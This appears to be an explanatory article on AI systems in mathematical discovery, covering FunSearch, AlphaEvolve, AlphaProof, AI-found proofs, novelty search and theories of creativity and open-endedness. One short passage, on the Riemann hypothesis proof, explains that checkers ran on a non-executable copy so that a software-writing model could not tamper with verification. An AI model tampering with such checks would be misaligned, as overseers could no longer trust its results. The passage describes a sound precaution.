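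Ellenberg defends the method more for its usefulness to mathematicians. He described the programs as richer than a list of numbers and said, "When I study them, I learn something." In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later released a version that needs neither expertise in machine learning nor a powerful computer. The experiments in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* used that kind of setup and cost about $10. The same paper warns that functions evolved for particular cases of a problem tend not to work well on other cases. DeepMind has since applied a successor, AlphaEvolve, to many more problems.

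### Whether the records still stand

The 512-point set is still the largest known in eight dimensions, according to *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026). Researchers publish tables of these records, so it is easier to check that nobody had reported a larger set than to check that nobody had reported AlphaDev's swap move.

Holden also shows how close the set is to older mathematics. His construction starts with the Hill cap and replaces two of its six coordinates with four new ones. Of the 112 points, 16 have zeros in both of the replaced coordinates, and each of these produces eight points. Each of the other 96 produces four:

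8 × 16 + 4 × 96 = 512

Apart from a change of coordinates, the result is the FunSearch set. Mathematicians could therefore have built it from a set they had known for 50 years, but no one had reported doing so. Applying the same construction to a known 236-point set in seven dimensions gives 1,104 points in nine dimensions. The previous record was 1,082. Two of the larger set's three layers are copies of the FunSearch set. Holden used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help explore the constructions.

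Zhai and colleagues broke the growth-rate record with another search guided by a language model, raising the bound to 2.2203, and Eric Naslund then announced 2.22175. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) proved that for every cap set, there is one in a higher dimension with a better growth rate. Combining repeated copies of a single cap set therefore cannot achieve the best possible growth rate.

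*A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, November 2026) proved that the growth rate is above 2.2292. This improved on Naslund's bound by more than three times as much as FunSearch had improved on Tyrrell's. Earlier constructions, including the one behind FunSearch's bound, required the small building blocks to be free of lines. Lu allowed lines in the building blocks and used a different mechanism to keep lines out of the final set. FunSearch could not have found this construction, because its skeleton limited the search to admissible sets.

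## Do the AI discoveries in mathematics since 2025 still come from confined search?

Only some do. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof had looser limits than AlphaZero and FunSearch, but people still fixed in advance how to score their results. The best-known results of late 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came from general AI models trained on text about almost every subject. A computer checked the finished proofs, but the search for them was not confined to a formal domain.

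### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch could rewrite only one short function, and the rest of the program stayed as people had written it. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite a whole program. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats much the same cycle as FunSearch, in which a language model varies earlier programs and the evaluator scores the results. The model's prompt can also include the earlier programs' scores, as well as background material from the user, such as equations or research papers.

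Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs it needs to generate | Millions | Thousands |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Earlier solutions, scores and background |
| Effect of a better language model | None | Better results |
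| Scores it can optimise | One | Several at once |

AlphaEvolve benefits from better language models, so more of its success presumably comes from what those models learned in training. Its scoring can also be less formal than FunSearch's, because users can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity.

### The 48-multiplication scheme

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method multiplies sums of entries, so that unwanted terms cancel. For example, it computes the top right entry of the result as

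a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

This still takes two multiplications, but the method reuses both products in other entries. A 4 × 4 matrix is also a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

AlphaEvolve found a scheme that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, using 48 multiplications. Each multiplication combines a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries with a weighted sum of the second's, and each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the 48 products. A scheme therefore consists of 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights. It is correct if the weights satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check exactly.

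AlphaEvolve searched for a program that would find the weights, not for the weights themselves. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it started from a minimal skeleton and designed much of the program, which adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error. Its 15 rounds of edits changed how the program set its starting weights and measured its error, among other things. These are standard concerns in machine learning, and the language models had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about them. The search therefore drew on much broader knowledge than AlphaZero's did, though the score was just as strict.

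### Earlier and equivalent schemes

Novikov and colleagues called the scheme the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the MaplePrimes forum, points out that Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, and that Waksman needed only 46 in 1970. Winograd's method uses this identity:

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

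One new multiplication gives two of the products needed for an entry, and the method can reuse a₁a₂ along a whole row and b₁b₂ down a whole column. But the identity requires b₂a₂ to equal a₂b₂. This holds for numbers but generally not for matrices, so Winograd's method does not work on a matrix made of blocks.

AlphaEvolve's scheme does work on blocks, so a program can apply it repeatedly to large matrices. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five rounds need 48<sup>5</sup> multiplications instead of 49<sup>5</sup>, about 10% fewer. The older methods therefore do not undermine AlphaEvolve's result.

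Igor Kaporin's scheme, announced in 2024, is a more serious rival. It also uses 48 multiplications and complex numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme, but Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, credit Kaporin with one dated a year earlier. The title of Kaporin's paper, as listed in the references of *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, describes the scheme as "exact up to the floating point tolerance". This suggests that the scheme was checked numerically, which is weaker than an exact check and may explain the disagreement.

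AlphaEvolve's scheme still appears to be new, although it was probably not the first to use 48 multiplications. Mathematicians treat two schemes as equivalent if a change of coordinates turns one into the other. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) presents an equivalent of AlphaEvolve's scheme that uses only fractions. Moran and colleagues proved that Kaporin's scheme has no equivalent without complex numbers, so the two schemes cannot be equivalent.

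The scheme has had little practical effect so far. The original version needs 1,264 additions, compared with 132 for an optimised version of Strassen's method applied twice. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the additions and other minor operations to 204, but reports no measured gain in speed.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, which gives some idea of how often it works. It matched the best known construction for about 75% of them, improved on it for about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Many of the constructions it matched are probably the best possible.

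Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. The paper also describes the problems where AlphaEvolve did worse than the existing literature.

AlphaEvolve usually wrote programs that search for a construction, each with a time limit such as 100 seconds. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. In another mode, AlphaEvolve had to write one program that worked for every size of a problem. It did better in this mode when it had access to earlier solutions only for small sizes, which seems to have pushed it towards simpler and more general ideas.

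Advice from people made a large difference. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a small Nikodym set, a set of points in a q × q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Without hints, it left out only about q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that about q<sup>3/2</sup> points could be left out, a hint nobody can give with certainty for an open problem. It eventually found several ways to do so. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that raises the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million.

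The language models' training data makes novelty harder to judge. For a related problem in four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction largely the same as a published one. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve the paper, but its language models may have been trained on it. AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of joseki is better evidence of independent discovery, because the program was trained without any human games.

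Georgiev and colleagues usually needed a few hours at most to set up a problem. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. The difference may be that established mathematical problems often come with a ready-made score.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long to find. They do not recommend it for problems that need deep new insights. Tao similarly sees its advantage in breadth, because it can scan many problems for places where the literature could be improved, and experts can then pursue the promising ones.

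### AlphaProof

AlphaEvolve searches for objects that a program can score. A statement about infinitely many cases usually needs a proof. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof.

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem like a game, and its search and training work much as AlphaZero's do. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a command in Lean. For example, a proof that n(n + 1) is always even could use a command that splits the problem into cases for even and odd n. Lean rejects illegal commands and detects when a proof is complete.

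Unlike AlphaZero, which started with no prior training, AlphaProof first learned from code and mathematical text, then trained on millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it reached the level of a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took days to solve some of them.

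Of the systems since 2025, AlphaProof comes closest to AlphaZero's kind of confinement, because its permitted steps and its scoring were both formal. But the contest problems it solved already had solutions, so its success shows that it could find proofs by itself, not that it could discover new mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues later used it to formalise a new result. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, a general model called Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The proof in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the team checked it by hand.

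### A formal check on a general searcher

In 2025, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without the confinement to Lean that had kept every step of AlphaProof's legal. Since then, general models have also produced new mathematics. Their results differ from AlphaZero's in what the system knew and what it was allowed to do:

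| System | What it learned from | Steps it could take | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Its own games | Legal moves | The rules of the game |
| AlphaEvolve | Text and code | Edits to a program | Usually a program that scores each candidate |
| AlphaProof | Text and code, then its own attempts at proofs | Commands in Lean | Lean, at every step |
| General models | Text on almost every subject | Anything they can write | For the proofs described below, Lean or a similar program |

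A proof checker such as Lean checks whether a finished proof is valid, but it does not limit what the AI system knows or does while looking for one. AlphaZero could only play board games, whereas a general model that proves theorems can also write software or give advice. Such a model's success is therefore weak evidence about what a confined search can achieve.

These systems are broad even within mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results by one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in fields that include geometry, group theory and quantum complexity. The user may also contribute little expertise. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture by a method no human had thought of.

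### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This function encodes the prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close to its expected value as possible.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee had asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. Nobody had set Claude the related problem, but people could still recognise the result as valuable, whereas AlphaZero's training gave no credit for a good idea in a lost game.

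The mathematician James Maynard said at the time that none of these approaches offered a path to the hypothesis itself (TechSpot). Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

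The proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note and, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, observes, no conventional paper. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
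- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them. This precaution matters more when the searcher is a general model that can write software than when it is a Go program, which cannot tamper with the rules that decide who won.

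Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks, which also confirmed a more general version of the hypothesis. Understanding the proof is taking longer. By 22 November, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove. Three days later, a 76,000-line version of the Lean proof appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

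Other researchers have built systems that deliberately change their intermediate goals. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes an automated workflow that chooses and revises its own questions on the way to a fixed target. It solved three long-standing problems, including a 2014 conjecture by Le Gall about random triangulations, and each proof used results it reached only after revising its goals. Simpler runs failed on two of the three problems, but they ran under different conditions, so it is unclear how much the revisions helped.

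### Unique games and invariant subspaces

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable gets one label from a fixed set. Each rule links two variables, and the label of one determines the label the other must have. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

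The conjecture implies that many standard approximation methods are the best possible. For example, a method from the 1990s divides a network into two groups and guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links between them. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, together with a formal version for Lean. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is good evidence that the proof went beyond what experts knew, but a general model produced it, and people posed the conjecture.

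The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ideas such as length and angle to infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every bounded linear transformation of such a space, with complex numbers as coordinates, maps some closed subspace other than the zero point and the whole space into itself. In ordinary space, for example, a rotation moves most points but maps its axis to itself. Mathematicians did not know the answer for decades.

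On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that resolves the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing a transformation with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an article on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

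That makes the result a counterexample, but a search like FunSearch could not have found it by testing candidates. A program can check a cap set by examining a finite list of points, while checking this transformation requires proving that none of infinitely many subspaces works.

### How many results are counterexamples

Some AI results can be checked by direct calculation, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that AI found in July 2026. The conjecture is about when a transformation built from polynomials can be reversed by another one. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who considered the counterexample less important than a proof would have been. The article also cites the view that AI could not yet produce reliable step-by-step proofs, but results in the following months overturned that view.

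*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user djbinder, provides evidence that most of the recent AI results were not counterexamples that a computer could easily check. Such counterexamples would resemble FunSearch's cap sets, and confined searches might have found many of them. The post ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

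So about four-fifths of the AI results were not counterexamples, and even some of the counterexamples, such as the one for invariant subspaces, needed a difficult proof. But the count measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is only a rough guide to its difficulty.

### Whether a confined search could have found the proofs

Someone could object that the finished proofs lie inside a formal domain. Lean's rules determine which steps are legal, so the shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis was always a possible Lean proof, just as move 37 was always a legal move in Go.

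That is true, but a search also needs a way to find the proof. If each of the 76,000 lines offered only two choices, there would be about 10<sup>22,878</sup> combinations, compared with about 10<sup>170</sup> positions in Go. AlphaZero learned which moves were worth examining from its own games, whereas Claude had learned from centuries of human mathematics and Alpöge helped guide it. A fairer test of confinement would be to train a system on Lean alone, starting from random steps, and see which open problems it could solve.

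## Why can a short list of rules hold so many surprises?

The rules of a formal domain determine all of their consequences, including those nobody has worked out. The rules of Go determine who would win from any position with perfect play, and the definition of a cap set determines the size of the largest one in eight dimensions. Nobody could carry out all the calculations needed to find every such fact, so a search confined to the domain can surprise even the people who wrote its rules.

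### How much the rules leave unexplored

Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives 3<sup>361</sup> arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>172</sup>. Only about 1.2% of them are legal, because every group of stones must have an empty point next to it. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, computed the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.1 × 10<sup>170</sup>.

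Recorded human games cover almost none of the legal positions in Go. The database that Beheim used contained 124,534 games in July 2024, nearly all of them played since 1600. According to *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021), AlphaGo's developers drew 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players. At that rate, the database holds about 22 million positions, or one for every 10<sup>163</sup> legal ones. If people had played a billion times as many games as they recorded, the ratio would still be one in 10<sup>154</sup>. Even if AlphaGo had examined 60,000 positions a second since the Big Bang, it would have examined fewer than 10<sup>23</sup>.

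Go has far more possible games than positions, because players can reach the same position by many routes and captures free up points for new stones. A two-by-two board has 57 legal positions but 386,356,909,593 possible games, according to an American Go Association article.

Exploring Go leads to discoveries because its rules interact. One stone can affect several groups, sometimes long after a player placed it, so good play has patterns that are hard to work out from the rules. The number of possible positions wouldn't be enough by itself. A lottery with 10<sup>170</sup> tickets would be just as large and contain nothing to learn, and most legal Go positions are jumbles that no sensible game would reach.

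The cap set problem has even more possibilities. A set can include or leave out each of the 6,561 points in eight dimensions, so there are 2<sup>6,561</sup> possible sets, or about 10<sup>1,975</sup>. About 10<sup>779</sup> of them have exactly 512 points. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* puts the search space at about 3<sup>1,600</sup>, or 10<sup>763</sup>, which is close to the number of sets with 496 points, the old record.

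### Why a search can keep what an expert would reject

Checking one of these sets is easy. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can take each of the 130,816 pairs in a 512-point set and check whether the third point is also in the set. FunSearch could therefore test on the order of a million programs and keep any that scored well, however odd they looked.

Experts have to dismiss most ideas without testing them, and they tend to favour familiar ones. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, describe the Einstellung effect, in which a standard solution comes to mind first and makes a better one hard to see. In one experiment, the effect lowered chess players' strength by about one standard deviation compared with a control group.

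Commentators can make the same mistake. In a 2006 match against Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, the chess program Deep Fritz made a rook manoeuvre that commentators ridiculed as a poor player's idea. The manoeuvre provoked weaknesses around Kramnik's king, which helped the program win with an attack on the other side of the board. Unlike the later AlphaZero, Deep Fritz had not taught itself chess, so calculation and a hand-written formula for scoring positions were enough to produce this kind of surprise.

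Exact scoring is a greater advantage in mathematics than in games. FunSearch's evaluator measured every finished cap set exactly, whereas the rules of Go give an exact score only at the end of a game. Until then, the search relies on the value network's estimates, which can be badly wrong, as KataGo's were in the ring attack.

### Where people had not looked

Human players have explored some parts of Go more than others. Beheim and other researchers accounted for how well moves perform and still found that players choose them partly because other people play them. One person's opinion can also lead players to abandon a move. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move in a known opening. The move had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it soon vanished from professional play.

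Halina gives examples of conventions that AlphaGo broke. According to one proverb, "the second line is the route to defeat", yet players now credit AlphaGo with a corner sequence, the giant crawl, that involves playing along the second line repeatedly. AlphaGo also regularly left standard corner sequences unfinished to play elsewhere. Proverbs and memorised sequences help people learn a game too complicated to calculate, but they also discourage people from checking the alternatives.

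Mathematicians also had conventions, and they set the previous record for cap sets in eight dimensions by combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way. FunSearch's starting program contained no such method, so the search could find a large set without it.

But convention was often right. After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", but *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a study that replayed 300 years of human games and found that players' moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, when players could learn from such programs, but the longer trend suggests that people had already been improving on their own.

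### What learned guidance contributes

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 3.9 billion sequences. If only five moves are worth considering at each turn, there are 625 sequences. AlphaGo's policy network narrows the search in a similar way.

Halina reports that after training on human games, the policy network predicted an expert's next move 56% of the time. After further training through self-play, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, an amateur-level program, without looking ahead.

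FunSearch's language model and its preference for short programs guided its search. A million attempts among 10<sup>779</sup> sets would be hopeless if large cap sets had no pattern that a short program could describe. Hughes and colleagues point out that the constraints of a game also make it feasible to search for things that are both new and learnable.

Guided search can also miss solutions, as AlphaZero did with some chess puzzles. Self-play removes human habits from the training data, but it can introduce new ones.

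### When the objective points the wrong way

A search that keeps only high-scoring candidates may throw away the ones it needs to reach a solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. Escaping requires pushing the fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. The paper calls an objective deceptive if following it leads a search away from the solution.

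Their main experiment used a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using sensors that detected walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary method called NEAT repeatedly made variations on the networks and selected some of them to produce the next generation. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of selecting them:

- Objective search rewarded a robot for ending close to the goal.
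- Novelty search rewarded it for ending far from where other robots had ended.
- Random selection ignored what the robot did.

The novelty score was

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [d(x, μ₁) + … + d(x, μₖ)]

where x is the place where the robot ended, μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places where other robots ended, and d is the squared distance between two places. The experiment used k = 15 and included an archive of earlier robots that had been novel in their time. A robot in a crowded dead end therefore scored almost nothing, even if the goal was just behind the wall.

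Each run could test up to 250,000 robots. The table shows how many runs reached the goal:

| Maze | Objective search | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 robots on average to find a solution, and objective search needed 56,334. In the hard maze, robots first had to move far away from the goal. Objective search kept selecting robots that got stuck in dead ends near the goal, and did no better than random selection. Novelty search stopped rewarding dead ends once robots had filled them, so it favored robots that ended somewhere new, including further along the correct route.

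Lehman and Stanley designed the maze to be deceptive, and a robot's final position is an unusually suitable measure of novelty when the task is to reach a place. They also found that novelty search did better on a harder task, evolving simulated two-legged robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for objective search. But they warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. It does not favour refining a solution once it has found one, and its search can be wasted in a space that is too large.

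The missing walls show how serious that second problem can be. Robots could wander into the empty area outside the maze and earn novelty by stopping in slightly different places, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search had succeeded almost every time with the walls in place, but it failed 95% of the time without them.

So the experiment is evidence against fixed objectives but not against confinement itself. Novelty search dropped the objective, but it still depended on the walls, the robot's possible movements stayed fixed, and the robot had no contact with the world outside the simulation.

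Stanley's slides for a 2014 Santa Fe Institute workshop describe a similar failure with pictures. People had bred images on a computer by repeatedly choosing ones that interested them, and one line of descent led to a skull, though the earlier images in it had not looked like skulls. When a program selected images for their resemblance to that skull, it produced terrible results after 30,000 generations.

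### How self-play and populations help

Self-play keeps the rule for winning fixed but changes the opponent. A beginner who played only champions would lose every game and learn little about which moves were better. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so even a small improvement wins more games. The opponent then improves too, and the next small improvement again wins more games, without anyone having to identify the intermediate steps beforehand.

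It also helps to score only the result, as AlphaZero's training did. A chess program that tried to collect as many pieces as possible would reject most of AlphaZero's sacrifices.

Lehman and Stanley list three ways in which competition between evolving opponents can break down. Both sides may settle into mediocre play. They may cycle through strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors, where each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one. Or one side may get so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from losing.

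Self-play largely avoids a gap in strength between opponents because both are the same program. AlphaGo's policy network also trained against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. This made it less likely to keep cycling through the same strategies, because a strategy that lost to old versions would gain little. Neither measure ensures that the program meets every kind of position.

FunSearch used a population of programs instead of an opponent. It separated the programs into islands and grouped those on each island by their scores on the test inputs. It chose each group with a probability proportional to e<sup>s/T</sup>, where s is the group's score and T is a setting that controls how strongly the search prefers high scores. A group that scores T points below another is still about 37% as likely to be chosen, so weaker programs can serve as steps towards better ones.

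But all the islands used the same score, so they could all reach dead ends. The maze experiment suggests that variety alone is not enough, because NEAT already protected unusual networks from competition and still failed in 37 of 40 runs when the objective guided its search. Zahavy and colleagues went further and rewarded difference directly when they trained their team of chess players. In FunSearch, people supplied some of what the score missed, such as the value of the symmetry they noticed in one function.

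### Exploring a space and transforming it

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds out what the rules of a conceptual space, or way of thinking, allow. Transformational creativity changes those rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. For example, Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop chemists' assumption that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms before he could think of benzene as a ring.

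If the conceptual space is the search space that people gave each system, then all of the confined systems were exploring:

| System | What it explored | What it could not change |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and AlphaZero | Legal moves | The rules of the game |
| AlphaDev | Sequences of instructions | The available instructions |
| FunSearch | Short functions, often combining earlier ones | The skeleton and the score |
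| AlphaEvolve | Larger programs, including search methods | The user's evaluator |
| AlphaProof | Proofs in Lean | Lean's rules and the statement to prove |

Boden observes that scientists and artists spend nearly all their time on exploration, and she does not regard it as inferior. She accepts that the boundary between exploring rules and changing them is vague, since even a trivial change allows something new. But she takes seriously a criticism of BACON, a family of programs that rediscovered Boyle's law and Kepler's third law from data. Programmers had designed them to look for mathematical relationships, whereas the scientists' greater achievement was arguably to ask whether nature followed any. People similarly chose the games AlphaZero played and the problems FunSearch worked on.

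Halina argues that AlphaGo's creativity was transformational. She relies on one of Boden's books, which defines a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. By that definition, the relevant space is human Go theory, and AlphaGo changed it by showing that moves considered bad under the theory could be good.

Both descriptions can be correct, because AlphaGo explored the legal moves and, by doing so, changed how professionals thought about them. Halina's claim that the change was radical is harder to accept, because Beheim found only a modest, short-lived disruption in how people open the game.

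AlphaGo also could not cope with a change to the rules. Halina gives the example of Tibetan Go, which awards extra points to a player who occupies all four corners. Human players can adapt to it, but AlphaGo could not play it successfully. Hassabis sets a much higher standard for true invention, which is to create a game as deep and elegant as Go.

Lu's 2026 work on cap sets is closer to Kekulé's step, because it dropped the assumption that the building blocks must be free of lines.

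A program can contain rules for changing its own rules, and Boden cites one from 1992 that evolved a method for sorting numbers. Critics reply that the rules for making changes still limit what the program can become, so it can never acquire a fundamentally new ability. Boden counters with an experiment in which researchers evolved electronic circuits in real hardware. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but one circuit became a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour also depended on a soldering iron left plugged in on a workbench. A simulation of the circuit alone would have contained neither the monitor nor the soldering iron. The search found a new ability through contact with the physical world, which a confined search lacks.

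## Does the supply of surprises in a confined domain run out?

How long a confined search can keep surprising people depends on how much there is to discover within its rules and on who is observing. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended only if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer.

### Novel and learnable

The observer sees a sequence of products, such as a laboratory's papers or successive versions of a Go program, and uses the earlier ones to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting product number T after seeing only the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The products are novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that

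E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, if the observer stopped learning at any point, there would always be something further ahead that was harder to predict. The products are learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that seeing more of the earlier products always helps in predicting a later one.

Hughes and colleagues use a noisy television to show why both conditions are needed. A television that shows random static is learnable, because an observer can work out how often each shade appears. After that, no later picture is harder to predict than any other, so the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching to channels with different, arbitrary patterns of noise, each switch can be a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

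### Why AlphaGo counts as open-ended but narrow

In AlphaGo's case, the products are the successive versions of the program produced in training. Hughes and colleagues argue that these are novel to professionals because they win with moves that professionals consider unlikely, and learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play can do better against it. For the second claim they cite Shin and colleagues, who measured the quality of moves in games between people, not results against AlphaGo. The claim is plausible, but it needs a more direct test.

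Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo narrow because this kind of self-play can't by itself make discoveries that combine insights from different fields. They say people find AlphaGo's play novel and learnable "largely because it was humans who invented the game". Go has survived for centuries because people find it difficult but can keep getting better at it. With arbitrary rules, play might be trivial or impossible to understand. So the people who invented Go, and those who kept playing it, deserve some of the credit for what AlphaGo found.

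Whether AlphaZero's play seems novel depends on the observer. An average player finds it novel earlier in training than an expert does, but eventually can no longer learn from it. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy, and judged each version of AlphaZero by its results against that strategy, would never find anything novel.

### AdA and finite open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues also define a system as finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023).

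AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world, where it faces unfamiliar tasks and has to discover hidden rules by trial and error. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when the two come close together. During training, a program selects tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for AdA's current abilities. Someone who followed its training would keep seeing new skills, in an order that made some sense.

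According to Hughes and colleagues, the novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. They blame limits in the variety of the tasks and in the size of AdA's neural network. The original experiments fit this explanation, since AdA did better with a larger network and a larger pool of tasks. When the team compared networks of different sizes, all of them were still improving, but more slowly than before.

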